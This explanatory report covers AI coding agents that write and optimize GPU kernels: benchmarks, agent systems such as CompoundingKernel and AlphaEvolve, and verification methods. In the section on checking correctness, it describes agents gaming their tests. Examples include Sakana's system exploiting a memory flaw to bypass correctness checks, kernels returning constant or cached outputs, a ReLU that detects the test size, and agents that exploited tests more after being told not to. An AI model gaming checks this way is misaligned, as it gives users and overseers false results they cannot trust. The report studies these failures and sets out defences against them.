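5. The test program times the candidate over 50 runs, after 10 warm-up runs. It fixes the chip's clock speed and clears the shared cache before each run, so that leftover data can't make the kernel look faster.
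6. If the cause of a slowdown is unclear, the agent can run a profiler, which shows what the kernel spends its time waiting for.
7. The agent plans a change and returns to step 2.

Agents may rarely need the profiler. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents profiled fewer than 2% of candidates but looked up earlier results about twice per candidate.

The simplest way to organize the repeated attempts is to let one agent work for hours. Some developers instead run many agents in parallel, keep an archive of past kernels, and start each new attempt from one of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this kind of evolutionary search. A larger search is not always more efficient. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that a single agent that condenses its own history when it gets too long made code 1.60 times as fast after writing 13 kernels, while a search method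 called AdaExplore needed 100. The count of 13 leaves out the steps the agent spent reading and exploring.

Some developers also train the model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for kernels that are correct and fast. Kevin-32B, for example, was trained with 16 parallel attempts per task, each with 8 rounds of revision, and got no reward if it fell back on PyTorch's own operations. Qu and colleagues note that developers have tested such models mostly on an older benchmark, KernelBench. The strongest results on Blackwell chips have come from general models with no extra training for kernels.

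Kernels written in Triton are short and can run on several makers' chips, but the language gives less control over the hardware. Of the 235 final kernels from CompoundingKernel, 214 are in CUDA C++, 13 in CuTe-DSL and 6 in Triton, and 2 mix languages. Nearly all contain some PTX, NVIDIA's assembly-like language. The median kernel has about 7,000 lines, and agents write kernels faster than people can review them.

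### KernelBench and METR's study

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs for language models to speed up. Its main measure is the share of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the original, for a chosen p. Early models did poorly, with an average speedup of only 1.05 times even when taking the best result from several models.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports that better tools and more attempts raised this figure considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent ran 8 attempts at a time, each starting from the original code or an earlier solution, and made up to 300 attempts per task. The average speedup was 1.81x with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01x when taking the best kernel from any model for each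 task.

METR spent up to $35 per agent, compared with about $1 in the original study. It estimated that the cost would pay off for programs that run for more than 27 hours on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, a 27-hour program would finish in 15 hours.

These speedups were over plain PyTorch code, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates that perfect kernels would run KernelBench's single operations 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch and its complete models 54.6 times as fast. METR's agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. METR concluded that its results did not show agents could replace expert kernel engineers, and doubted that a similar agent could ever write such sophisticated kernels.

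### Measuring distance from the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench compares kernels' runtimes with the "speed of light", the shortest time the hardware should allow. Lin and colleagues extracted 7,400 pieces of code from 124 AI models and selected 235 problems. The problems consist of 94 single operations, 82 larger blocks, 33 operations in FP8 or FP4, and 26 operations used to run trained models. Only 46 are backward passes, so the benchmark covers training less well than inference.

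The limit comes from the roofline model and assumes perfect fusion. If T is the kernel's time, B the baseline's and L the limit, then:

score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 10. A kernel that takes 25 microseconds is four times as fast as the baseline but still takes 2.5 times as long as the limit. It scores 90 ÷ 105, or 0.86.

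Speedup alone is a poor guide to how much faster a program could still get. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the speedup of agent-written solutions over the original PyTorch programs and their remaining distance from the limit (r = 0.10).

NVIDIA also set the baseline using agents, not expert-written kernels. The agents optimized each PyTorch program using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and the fastest valid result became the baseline. A high speedup therefore doesn't show that an agent has beaten the best human engineers.

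### CompoundingKernel

On November 11, 2026, Amazon's CompoundingKernel ranked first on the three public SOL-ExecBench leaderboards it had entered. On the 209 problems in those leaderboards, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline. It also produced correct kernels for the benchmark's other 26 problems, but Amazon did not publish the speeds of those kernels.

Each problem has its own archive, which stores every correct kernel with its timings and the kernel it came from. A controller agent reads the archive and decides whether to improve a stored kernel or try a new design. It then gives each idle worker agent one change to make. The worker writes and tests the code, and normally stops at its first correct kernel. All the agents used Claude Opus 5.5, and more than a thousand ran at once. They received no existing kernels for the problems and never saw official scores,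 but they could use the web and NVIDIA's code libraries.

The table compares the results with the benchmark's estimates for perfect kernels.

| Problems | Number | Speedup over baseline | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.04 | about 10 | 2.5 |
| Larger blocks | 82 | 3.62 | about 10 | 2.8 |
| FP8 and FP4 operations | 33 | 9.19 | about 38 | 4.1 |

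The low-precision kernels have the highest average score, 0.91, but are furthest from the limit in relative terms. Their baselines were so slow that even a kernel well short of the limit closes most of the gap between the two. Not all of the remaining speedup is achievable, since real kernels rarely reach a chip's theoretical peak.

Plain matrix multiplications and complete layers had the lowest scores, at about 0.77. A strong baseline may partly explain this, because PyTorch already uses NVIDIA's tuned library for matrix multiplication. Two final kernels were slower than the baseline. One ran at 0.30 times the baseline's speed after a code review rejected a version that relied on a library.

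Keeping slower kernels in the archive sometimes led to faster ones later. For one FP4 layer, the controller had a worker rewrite the attention part of a kernel that was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline. The rewrite reduced the speedup to 1.52. Another worker found that this version was running out of registers and raised the speedup to 7.10. A third combined the new attention code with the best kernel so far and reached 13.97, and descendants of that kernel eventually reached 27.36. The benefit of the rewrite was limited, however, because the best kernel that did not descend from it reached 24.87.

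Qu and colleagues argue that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits this kind of search. Early in the run, about five jobs were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. Each job reserved a GPU while its code compiled on a CPU and while a command shell took 12 to 15 seconds to start. Fixing this and making several smaller changes let the same GPUs test 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

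A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Qu and colleagues compared the controller with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to improve. After 24 hours, the controller had the better kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it had also produced 2.4 times as many correct candidates. With equal numbers of candidates, it was ahead on only 15. The evidence is still indirect because Qu and colleagues never varied the number of agents alone.

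More measurements also bring diminishing returns. The first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total improvement in score. People still approved repairs to the system, chose which kernels to submit, and assigned more workers to problems where first place was within reach.

### Agents against expert libraries

In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written kernels with human-maintained libraries on a B200 GPU. They gave a general coding agent, mostly using Claude Fable 5.1, a short prompt asking it to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one without looking at that kernel's code. The agent had to build its own tests. On 8 of 10 operations, its kernels were 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast as the fastest library.

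On attention, the agent's backward pass ran at 1.14 times FlashAttention-4's speed, but its forward pass ran at only 0.77 times. Chen and colleagues timed a forward kernel from *AVO*, whose agent used the older Claude Opus 4.6, at 1.18 times FlashAttention-4's speed. *AVO*'s agent worked for seven days and had FlashAttention-4's source code, so it was improving on an expert design, while the other agent had to find its own.

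*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) falls between these two approaches. One agent runs, profiles and disassembles an expert's compiled kernel, then plans the new kernel's structure. A second agent writes the code from that plan. The paper reports that the resulting kernels matched or beat their references in 25 of 29 tests on H100s and B200s and were 10% faster on average. The references included FlashAttention-4, cuDNN and kernels from other agents. The average uses the best run for each test, so a single run would probably do worse.

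Many of these comparisons favour the agents because a library has to handle many input sizes, while an agent can tune its kernel for one. In the *JustGoal* experiments, each session optimized a kernel for a single size. On that task, a system with extra tools, reference material and a fixed workflow produced kernels that ran at 0.95 times the speed of those from the plain prompt. These additions did help when one kernel had to cover every size.

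### Using an expert's design

An agent can fall short because it doesn't find a good design or because it implements one badly. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *D2K-BENCH* by running agents on 26 tasks with and without a written explanation of an expert's design. The explanation covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but included no code.

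One task comes from Muon, an optimizer that repeatedly transforms a large gradient matrix, here 4,096 × 11,008. The direct method takes five steps, each with two multiplications by the large matrix, for a total of ten. The expert's method needs only four and does most of its computation on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. It can run faster than the "speed of light" for the original program because that limit is calculated for the original algorithm.

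The scores below are average speedups over the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for each task, with a penalty for failed tasks.

| Kernels written by | Without the expert's design | With the expert's design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | |

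Without help, GPT-6 Astra beat the experts by about 15%. The next two models came close to the experts only when given the experts' design, so much of their shortfall came from failing to find it themselves. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 gained much less from being given the design, which suggests that they also had trouble turning it into fast code. Even GPT-6 Astra didn't completely reproduce the experts' designs. An AI judge gave the implementations it wrote with guidance 79 out of 100.

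Other experiments supplied a different kind of expert knowledge and found no benefit from it. When Qu and colleagues required agents to read general reference material, the agents' final kernels were about 2% slower, a difference within the noise. General advice may repeat what a model already knows, whereas Li and colleagues gave the model a good solution to the specific problem.

### Other chips, transferred notes and costs

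Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing Triton kernels for six hardware platforms, including chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 83 to 96% of 110 PyTorch operations, depending on the platform. But its correct kernels ran at 0.86 times the speed of PyTorch's own on an NVIDIA A100 and at only 0.18 times on one of the two platforms the paper doesn't name. An agent called AutoKernel, using GLM-5.0, fell from 87% correct on NVIDIA to 25% on Iluvatar CoreX. Some failures came from compilers that crashed or lacked features, so better models alone wouldn't fix them.

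NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, was the hardest to match for speed. Claude Code wrote correct replacements for 94% of the 50 cuBLAS routines tested, but they ran at about half the speed of the originals. Zang and colleagues used models that are several generations old and allowed only 30 minutes per operation, so current agents would probably do better.

An agent could save time by reusing what it learned while writing kernels in another language. *MetaKernelBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 74 problems in two languages, CuTe-DSL and TIRx. An agent solved a problem in one language and wrote notes on its findings in plain English. A fresh agent using the same model then attempted the problem in the other language with these notes. Depending on the model and direction, the notes changed average performance by −19% to +29%, counting failures as large slowdowns. They made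 the result worse on 16 to 45% of problems. They helped in 71% of cases where the first agent had done better than an agent working without notes in the second language. Notes that ruled out alternatives without good evidence were more common where performance fell.

Writing a kernel with a coding agent can cost a few dollars or much more. In tests by Zang and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 1.45 million tokens per correct operation, while specialized kernel agents averaged 4.99 million. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.30 per million tokens. At that average price, a correct kernel would cost about $2 with Claude Code and about $7 with the specialized agents, though token prices differ between models.

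Searching for the fastest possible kernel costs far more. Qu and colleagues don't give the cost of CompoundingKernel, but they note that a system from NVIDIA and the coding company Cursor used 27 B200s for about three weeks on the same 235 problems. That is about 58 GPU-hours per problem, excluding the cost of the language model. METR estimated in 2025 that leading AI companies spend around five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture, so even a search like this could be cheap by comparison.

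### Do agents still need compilers?

If agents can write low-level code themselves, a compiler such as Triton's may be unnecessary. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes two groups of compiler developers who disagree about how much of such a compiler an agent needs.

The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler, want to keep a shared intermediate representation, the simplified form a compiler translates a program into before optimizing it. They argue that agents shouldn't have to rebuild it for every kernel, and that it lets tools check memory access and synchronization automatically. They expect that a system built on this representation may eventually stop compiling and only analyse and verify programs.

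Developers at the AI company Together found such a representation too restrictive. Agents that worked directly on the source code spent about 20% of their time reading it but produced faster code, because the representation couldn't express some optimizations. Giving agents a library of background knowledge reduced the speedup by 25 to 31% for the same optimization time, and strategies written by experts did worse than a one-line request to make the program as fast as possible. Together still relied on tools that measured kernels and ruled out poor options early.

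A compiler's analysis can reduce the number of tokens an agent uses, but the effect depends on the model. *The Canonical Parallel Form as a Substrate for Parallelizing Compilers* (2026) tested agents on programs for ordinary processors, giving some the original code and others a version that a compiler had already rearranged to run in parallel. The rearranged version didn't change how many programs the agents solved. For a typical program, it cut token use by 63% for Qwen3.8-27B but increased it by 51% for Kimi-K2.7-Code, which rewrote almost everything anyway.

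CompoundingKernel favors CUDA C++ and PTX, which suggests that agents can already do without high-level compilers when they have time to search. Compilers are still useful when a program has to run immediately, because they produce code without hours of testing. Barber, who works at Meta, expects developers to split compilers into separate tools rather than abandon them.

OpenAI is already simplifying Triton for coding agents. The compiler used to automatically combine a multiplication and the addition after it into a single instruction, which skips a rounding step and can change a kernel's results. OpenAI removed this rule and added the combined instruction explicitly to the kernels that needed it, using its Codex agent for large-scale changes of this kind. Small edits to a kernel are now less likely to have unexpected side effects, so an agent can more easily tell whether its change helped.

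## Checking that an agent's kernel is correct and faster

An agent keeps the kernels that its test program scores highly. If a kernel skips part of the work but still passes the tests, it looks faster than one that does all the work, and the search builds on it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used while failing the purpose of the task. False speedups can also come from a slow baseline or a faulty timer. Both kinds of error have inflated published results, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, and many of these errors are easy to detect.

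### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels, then improved them by evolutionary search. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381x for one kind of normalization and 147x for multiplying triangular matrices. The median speedup over KernelBench's 250 tasks was only 1.34x.

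Sakana also released about 30,000 of the kernels, which let outsiders check them. A Twitter user examined some, according to Import AI (2025), and third-party tests failed to confirm the claimed speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reproduces the correction and apology that Sakana had issued by February 24. The system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it had also exploited flaws in the tasks. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia headline carried by Techmeme.

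Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. This can happen if a test program runs the PyTorch version first and then frees the memory that holds the answer. The GPU may then assign that memory to the new kernel's output. If the kernel writes nothing, the correct answer is still in that memory, and the kernel passes the test in almost no time.

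The company's follow-up came in September 2025. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new agent on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded the tasks they considered flawed, more than 40% of the total, it fell to 1.49. Two of the excluded tasks show what had gone wrong:

- One kernel was 51 times as fast as PyTorch at multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The PyTorch program multiplied by the full matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, when it only needed to multiply each row by one number. The kernel was correct, but a small change to the PyTorch code would have removed much of the gain.
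- Another kernel was 124 times as fast. Its task averaged many values down to a single number and then applied a softmax, which always turns a single number into 1. The kernel wrote the resulting constant regardless of its input.

The stricter benchmark robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input sizes and sets of weights, and it covers backward passes. The best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and the gains for backward passes were smaller. Kernels for layer normalization and a small linear layer did worse at sizes that the agent had not optimized for, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

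*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) independently reviewed Sakana's original archive and found an even smaller gain. It used a language model to screen the fastest kernels for 59 problems and accepted a kernel for 52 of them. The accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as Sakana's own PyTorch baseline.

### How false speedups arise

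| Cause | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Slow baseline | The speedup shrinks against a tuned library, compiled PyTorch or a baseline in the same number format |
| Constant or nearly constant answer | The correct output barely changes when the input does |
| Loose tolerance | A kernel that returns zeros, or skips a step, still passes |
| Cached results | The kernel fails when the inputs or weights change but stay at the same memory address |
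| Timing that misses asynchronous work | The time is below the hardware limit, or doesn't grow with the input |
| Lucky measurements | The speedup shrinks when someone times the chosen kernel again |
| Tuning to the tested sizes | The speedup disappears at neighbouring sizes |

Tolerances are hard to set. A correct kernel may add numbers in a different order from PyTorch and round differently, so the check must allow some error, but a fixed tolerance can be far too loose for small outputs. The results of a softmax over 1,000 numbers average 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros can pass. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, but that can reject correct FP32 kernels, whose rounding errors in long sums may reach about 0.0006. In *MetaKernelBench*, instead of using a fixed tolerance, Chen and colleagues computed a reference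 answer in a higher-precision format and based the permitted error on how far the original PyTorch program was from it.

Timing errors often occur because the CPU sends a kernel to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. If a timer stops before the GPU finishes, it may record 0.01 milliseconds for a kernel that takes 5. A timer on the GPU can also miss work that the kernel sends to a different queue from the one the timer measures.

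Picking the fastest of many kernels tends to overstate its speed, even when each measurement is sound. Suppose an agent writes 100 equally fast kernels, and timing noise has a standard deviation of 3%. The best of the 100 will appear about 7.5% faster than average. Timing the winner again in a fresh session removes this bias.

Comparing a kernel's reported runtime with the minimum the hardware allows exposes the most extreme fake speedups. In one KernelBench task, a ReLU has to read and write 1.6 billion FP32 numbers, or 12.9 GB in total. An H200 with 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to move that much data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that was supposedly 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Even if PyTorch had taken 10 milliseconds, the kernel would have finished in a hundredth of the minimum time.

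The 2026 review of Sakana's archive also tested new agents and found that few of their exploits were fast enough to exceed the hardware limit, so a check against that limit would miss most of them. A language model that read the code caught many more. Without any filtering, one GPT-5.2 agent's reported speedup would have been 5.34x instead of 2.85x. GPT-5.2 often returned a constant or stored output, which weaker models rarely did. Once an agent found an exploit, it tended to keep using it in later attempts.

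Instructions did not reliably prevent this. In one setup, telling GPT-5-mini not to exploit the tests or rely only on PyTorch's own operations cut the number of PyTorch-only solutions from 345 to 51, but exploits rose from 50 to 95. PyTorch-only solutions are a problem for a benchmark of kernel writing, but a user who only wants a faster program may accept one.

### Repairing KernelBench

*KernelBench* originally compared a kernel's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs, all of the same size, and calculated the speedup from average running times. METR removed 45 flawed tasks, including some whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01 or hardly varied with the input. It also randomized the inputs and changed the timing method.

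The benchmark's developers then made the tasks larger. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the ReLU task had taken 0.013 milliseconds, so short that the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could distort the comparison. It now takes 6.97 milliseconds. *KernelBench v0.1* also reports that METR removed 43 tasks from the first three levels.

These repairs did not fix the baseline, which was too slow. KernelBench ran PyTorch in full FP32, although recent NVIDIA chips can multiply FP32 matrices much faster in a mode called TF32. This mode uses the tensor cores and shortens the mantissa to 10 bits, and a programmer can turn it on with one line of code. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned it on for the baseline. It also tested each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

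With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. None of the seven models tested wrote kernels that were faster than PyTorch on average, although GPT-5.5's were faster on 53% of the tasks. The new baseline mattered most for chains of operations that include a matrix multiplication, where it cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. The new inputs mattered more for single operations. They exposed the fake ReLU, which returned its input unchanged and had given the right answer only because KernelBench's inputs were all positive.

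The ReLU kernel checked for the exact size used in the test and ran a genuine kernel for any other size, so changing only the sizes would have missed the exploit. A good test changes the values too, and it still needs different sizes to catch kernels that are slow outside the original one. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch on the new inputs and found four more exploits.

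*KernelBench-Verified* is weak evidence about what current agents can do. Each model wrote five kernels per task without running any of them, whereas the agents that beat expert libraries tested and revised their code for hours. The new baseline may also be unfair to the kernels, whose times came from the original setup. A kernel that called NVIDIA's matrix library in full FP32 was therefore compared with a baseline in TF32. In BF16, where the kernels and PyTorch both use tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on chains of operations and 1.12 times as fast on complete models. They were still slower on single operations, at 0.90 times PyTorch's speed.

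### Kernels from a production service

A benchmark can have sound tests and still be a poor guide to gains in production. For *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what ran on Alibaba clusters that served about 20 models on more than 10,000 accelerators. From 1,303 recordings they took 30 operations in 440 sizes and weighted each operation by its share of GPU time. The agents could see the specifications but not the names of the deployed kernels or the hardware limits used for scoring.

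The tests ran mainly on a non-NVIDIA accelerator. Agents had to use FlyDSL, an AMD kernel language that hardly appears in their training data. The last column gives the speed on a typical operation, counting only operations for which the agent produced a correct kernel.

| Model | Correct | Running time spent in FlyDSL code | Weighted share of hardware limit | Speed relative to deployed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
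| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 5.9% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 10.7% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 0.33 |

A high pass rate can mislead because several models often passed by calling PyTorch or a ready-made library instead of writing the kernel, as the third column shows.

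Benchmark gains don't carry over partly because running time is concentrated in a few operations. Attention has 36.1% of the total weight, while a common normalization operation has only 2.5%, even though it accounts for 56 of the 440 sizes. If the weights are taken as shares of running time, doubling the speed of attention would make the whole service 22% faster, compared with 1.3% for the normalization. The agents did worst on compute-bound operations, which include those with the largest weights. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached only 0.9% of the hardware limit on these, compared with 21% on memory-bound operations.

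Another reason is that the deployed kernels are already well tuned. GPT-5.5's kernels were typically 3.06 times as fast as compiled PyTorch but slower than the ones Alibaba used.

The result changed when Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max more time, a profiler, a library of existing kernels and a procedure for repeated revision. On three operations, the new kernels were 1.06 to 1.31 times as fast as the deployed ones. The test was small, with one size per operation and a single timed run for each. Alibaba developed the procedure, so it has an interest in the outcome. Neither part of the study covers training.

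### What companies check before deployment

Companies that sell AI services have started publishing accounts of their agent-written kernels. They have a commercial interest in reporting success, but their descriptions of errors are useful. Li, Khudia and Jin of Databricks write in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* that new kernels are easy to produce and that checking them limits the pace of progress. When a kernel looks miraculously fast, they often find leftover work from an earlier run, a comparison between two different calculations, or a hidden assumption about the input.

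Baseten, which runs models for other companies, reports speeding up image generation with agent-written kernels. For one model in FP8, the time per generation step fell from 245.6 to 141.8 milliseconds, a 1.73x speedup. One change prepares the weights' scale factors when the model loads instead of before every multiplication. This leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so Baseten could require the new output to match the old one bit for bit. That is the strictest possible test of correctness, but it only works for changes that don't alter any rounding step.

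The company Wafer runs the same kernel repeatedly on the same input and compares the outputs bit for bit. This caught a kernel on an AMD chip that read beyond its shared memory and picked up whatever data was there. Some correct kernels would also fail this test, because their threads add numbers in an order that varies between runs.

### Why training needs stricter tests

A small kernel error during training changes the weights, and every later step starts from those changed weights, whereas an error during inference affects only the answer being generated.

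Suppose a kernel adds an error of 0.01% of a typical update to a weight at each step. After 100,000 steps, the errors add up to ten updates if they all have the same sign, but only about 3% of one update if they are random, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. A test that measures only the size of the error in a single call would miss this difference. Biased rounding in FlashAttention caused training failures of this kind after thousands of normal steps.

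A better test also averages the signed errors over many inputs, which exposes a bias. The inputs should include data saved from a real training run, because the FlashAttention bias depended on tied scores and values with the same sign, which random inputs rarely contain.

A kernel that uses a numerically unstable formula can also pass tests on some inputs and fail on others. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalization kernel that computed the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The variance of 10,000 and 10,002 is 1, but in FP32 both terms round to 100,020,000, so the formula gives 0. Zhang and colleagues found that the kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. Activations can grow more than threefold during training.

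Caching is another risk. Some agent-written kernels store a converted copy of the weights and reuse it as long as the weights stay at the same address. This works when the weights are fixed, but in training the optimizer changes them in place, so the kernel would keep using the old values. Baseten's method of preparing scale factors once, at loading time, would fail for the same reason.

### A checking procedure

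The cheapest checks come first, so that a false result wastes little time.

1. Write down the exact claim: the operation, input sizes, number formats, chip and baseline. Replace a weak baseline with the fastest available library or compiled version, using the same formats.
2. Calculate the hardware limit. If the kernel is more than about 10% faster than the limit, look for an error in the measurement or the calculation.
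3. Read the code, with help from a language model if it is long. Look for constants, skipped steps, stored results and branches that apply only to the tested size. The developer of an independent kernel benchmark, in a funding proposal on Manifund, reports disqualifying several impressive results after audits of this kind.
4. Test new values, including negative, very large and very small ones, as well as data from the real workload. Confirm that the correct answer changes with the input.
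5. Compare both the new kernel and the old one with a reference in a longer format. The new kernel's errors should be no larger than the old one's, and they should not lean in one direction.
6. Fill the output memory with NaNs before each test, and change the inputs and weights in place between runs. Also check some of the outputs from the timed runs, in case the kernel behaves differently there.
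7. Time both kernels in a fresh session on the same chip. Wait for all GPU work to finish, alternate between the two kernels, and report the typical time and its spread.
8. Repeat the timing at the sizes that occur in practice, weighted by how much time each one takes.
9. Run the whole program with each kernel. For training, start both runs from the same checkpoint and compare their losses and gradients. Keep the old kernel available, because some failures take thousands of steps to appear.

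### From kernel speedup to end-to-end speedup

Step 9 usually gives a much smaller number than step 7. One KernelBench task multiplies two matrices and then applies four short operations. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds in TF32 and the other operations 0.15, for a total of 0.95. If a fused kernel makes the short operations three times as fast, they take 0.05 milliseconds and the total falls to 0.85. The threefold speedup has become 1.12. If this whole sequence takes up 20% of a training step, Amdahl's law gives:

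1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/1.12) = 1.02

The step is about 2% faster.

Zhang and colleagues report a speedup of 1.70 for GPT-5.5's kernel on this task and attribute it to fusion. In BF16, the multiplication takes about 0.4 milliseconds, so by the same arithmetic the speedup could not exceed 0.55 ÷ 0.4, or 1.38, even if the other operations took no time. Either the estimated times are wrong or something besides fusion made the kernel faster.

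## Using agents to speed up whole training runs

Speeding up a whole training run is a larger job than writing a fast kernel. Someone has to find what limits the run, choose its number formats and parallel layout, and check that each change still helps at full scale. Coding agents have done parts of this job. They have tuned a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models, and cut the time of a small training run by about 1% after people had already spent two years optimizing it.

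Little published evidence shows whether agents can make the decisions that arise only with hundreds of chips. AI companies have evidence that agents speed up their research, but most of that evidence covers AI research as a whole.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

AlphaEvolve produced a rule for choosing tile sizes in Gemini's training. The best tile size for multiplying two matrices depends on their shapes, the chip's memory and any other operations fused into the kernel. Google's engineers used to search for the best size again whenever a shape changed, or spend months writing a rule by hand.

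In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the agent wrote the tile-size rule instead. It proposed code, and a test program timed the kernel on real TPUs with matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the other half tested the finished rule on shapes it had not been tuned for. Tile sizes don't affect which products the kernel adds up, so the agent could not gain speed by skipping work.

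The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind (2025) put the engineering time at weeks in its announcement.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the kernel's share of training time. If the share is p, making the kernel 1.23 times as fast saves p × (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.187p. For a saving of 1%, p is about 5%. Google rounded the saving to a whole percent, so the true share could be from 3 to 8%. Even making the kernel infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%, so any larger saving has to come from other parts of the run.

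Even a 1% saving is valuable in a large run. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, so 1% is 308,000 GPU-hours.

AlphaEvolve also improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and Borg is designed to avoid this. The agent wrote a short formula that ranks machines by how much of their free memory and processing capacity a job would use. Google tested the formula in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then on recent workloads not used in the search. In service, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's fleet.

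Two other results had less to do with training. The agent made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster for a model that Google serves on GPUs, and human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. It also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, although Google's chip-design software found the same improvement independently. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, according to Tamulevičius, one of its engineers.

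In all four projects, people chose the component to improve, supplied the starting code and wrote the program that scored each attempt. The agents in *AVO* and CompoundingKernel also worked towards targets people had set, and *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes the same division of labour in a kernel-writing contest. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that an agent can improve a known bottleneck, but it doesn't test whether an agent can find one.

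### Who set the speedrun records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test of that, because contestants can change almost any part of the training program. METR sorted the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Some contestants imported an existing tool, such as the FlashAttention-3 library. Others adapted a known idea, such as the pattern of connections between layers in U-Net, an image model. Others invented something new, such as the Muon optimizer.

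Early contestants mostly adopted known techniques, while later ones increasingly had to invent their own. METR estimates that each 1% of speedup takes about two hours of work with an imported change and about eight times as long with an invented one. People produced most of the progress, and ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup. Agents joined late. The contest credits record 72, from early 2026, to an AI agent, for example.

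The contest had been much harder for agents a year earlier. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested only whether they could reproduce improvements people had already made. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the training program behind one record and had to match the speed of the next. Some agents also got hints, ranging from pseudocode to a paper-style description. Even the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup.

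Results on that benchmark would be hard to interpret today, because newer models can recall the answers. METR found that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could name specific records from 2024. Starting from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named the change behind record 14.

### METR's expenditure horizon

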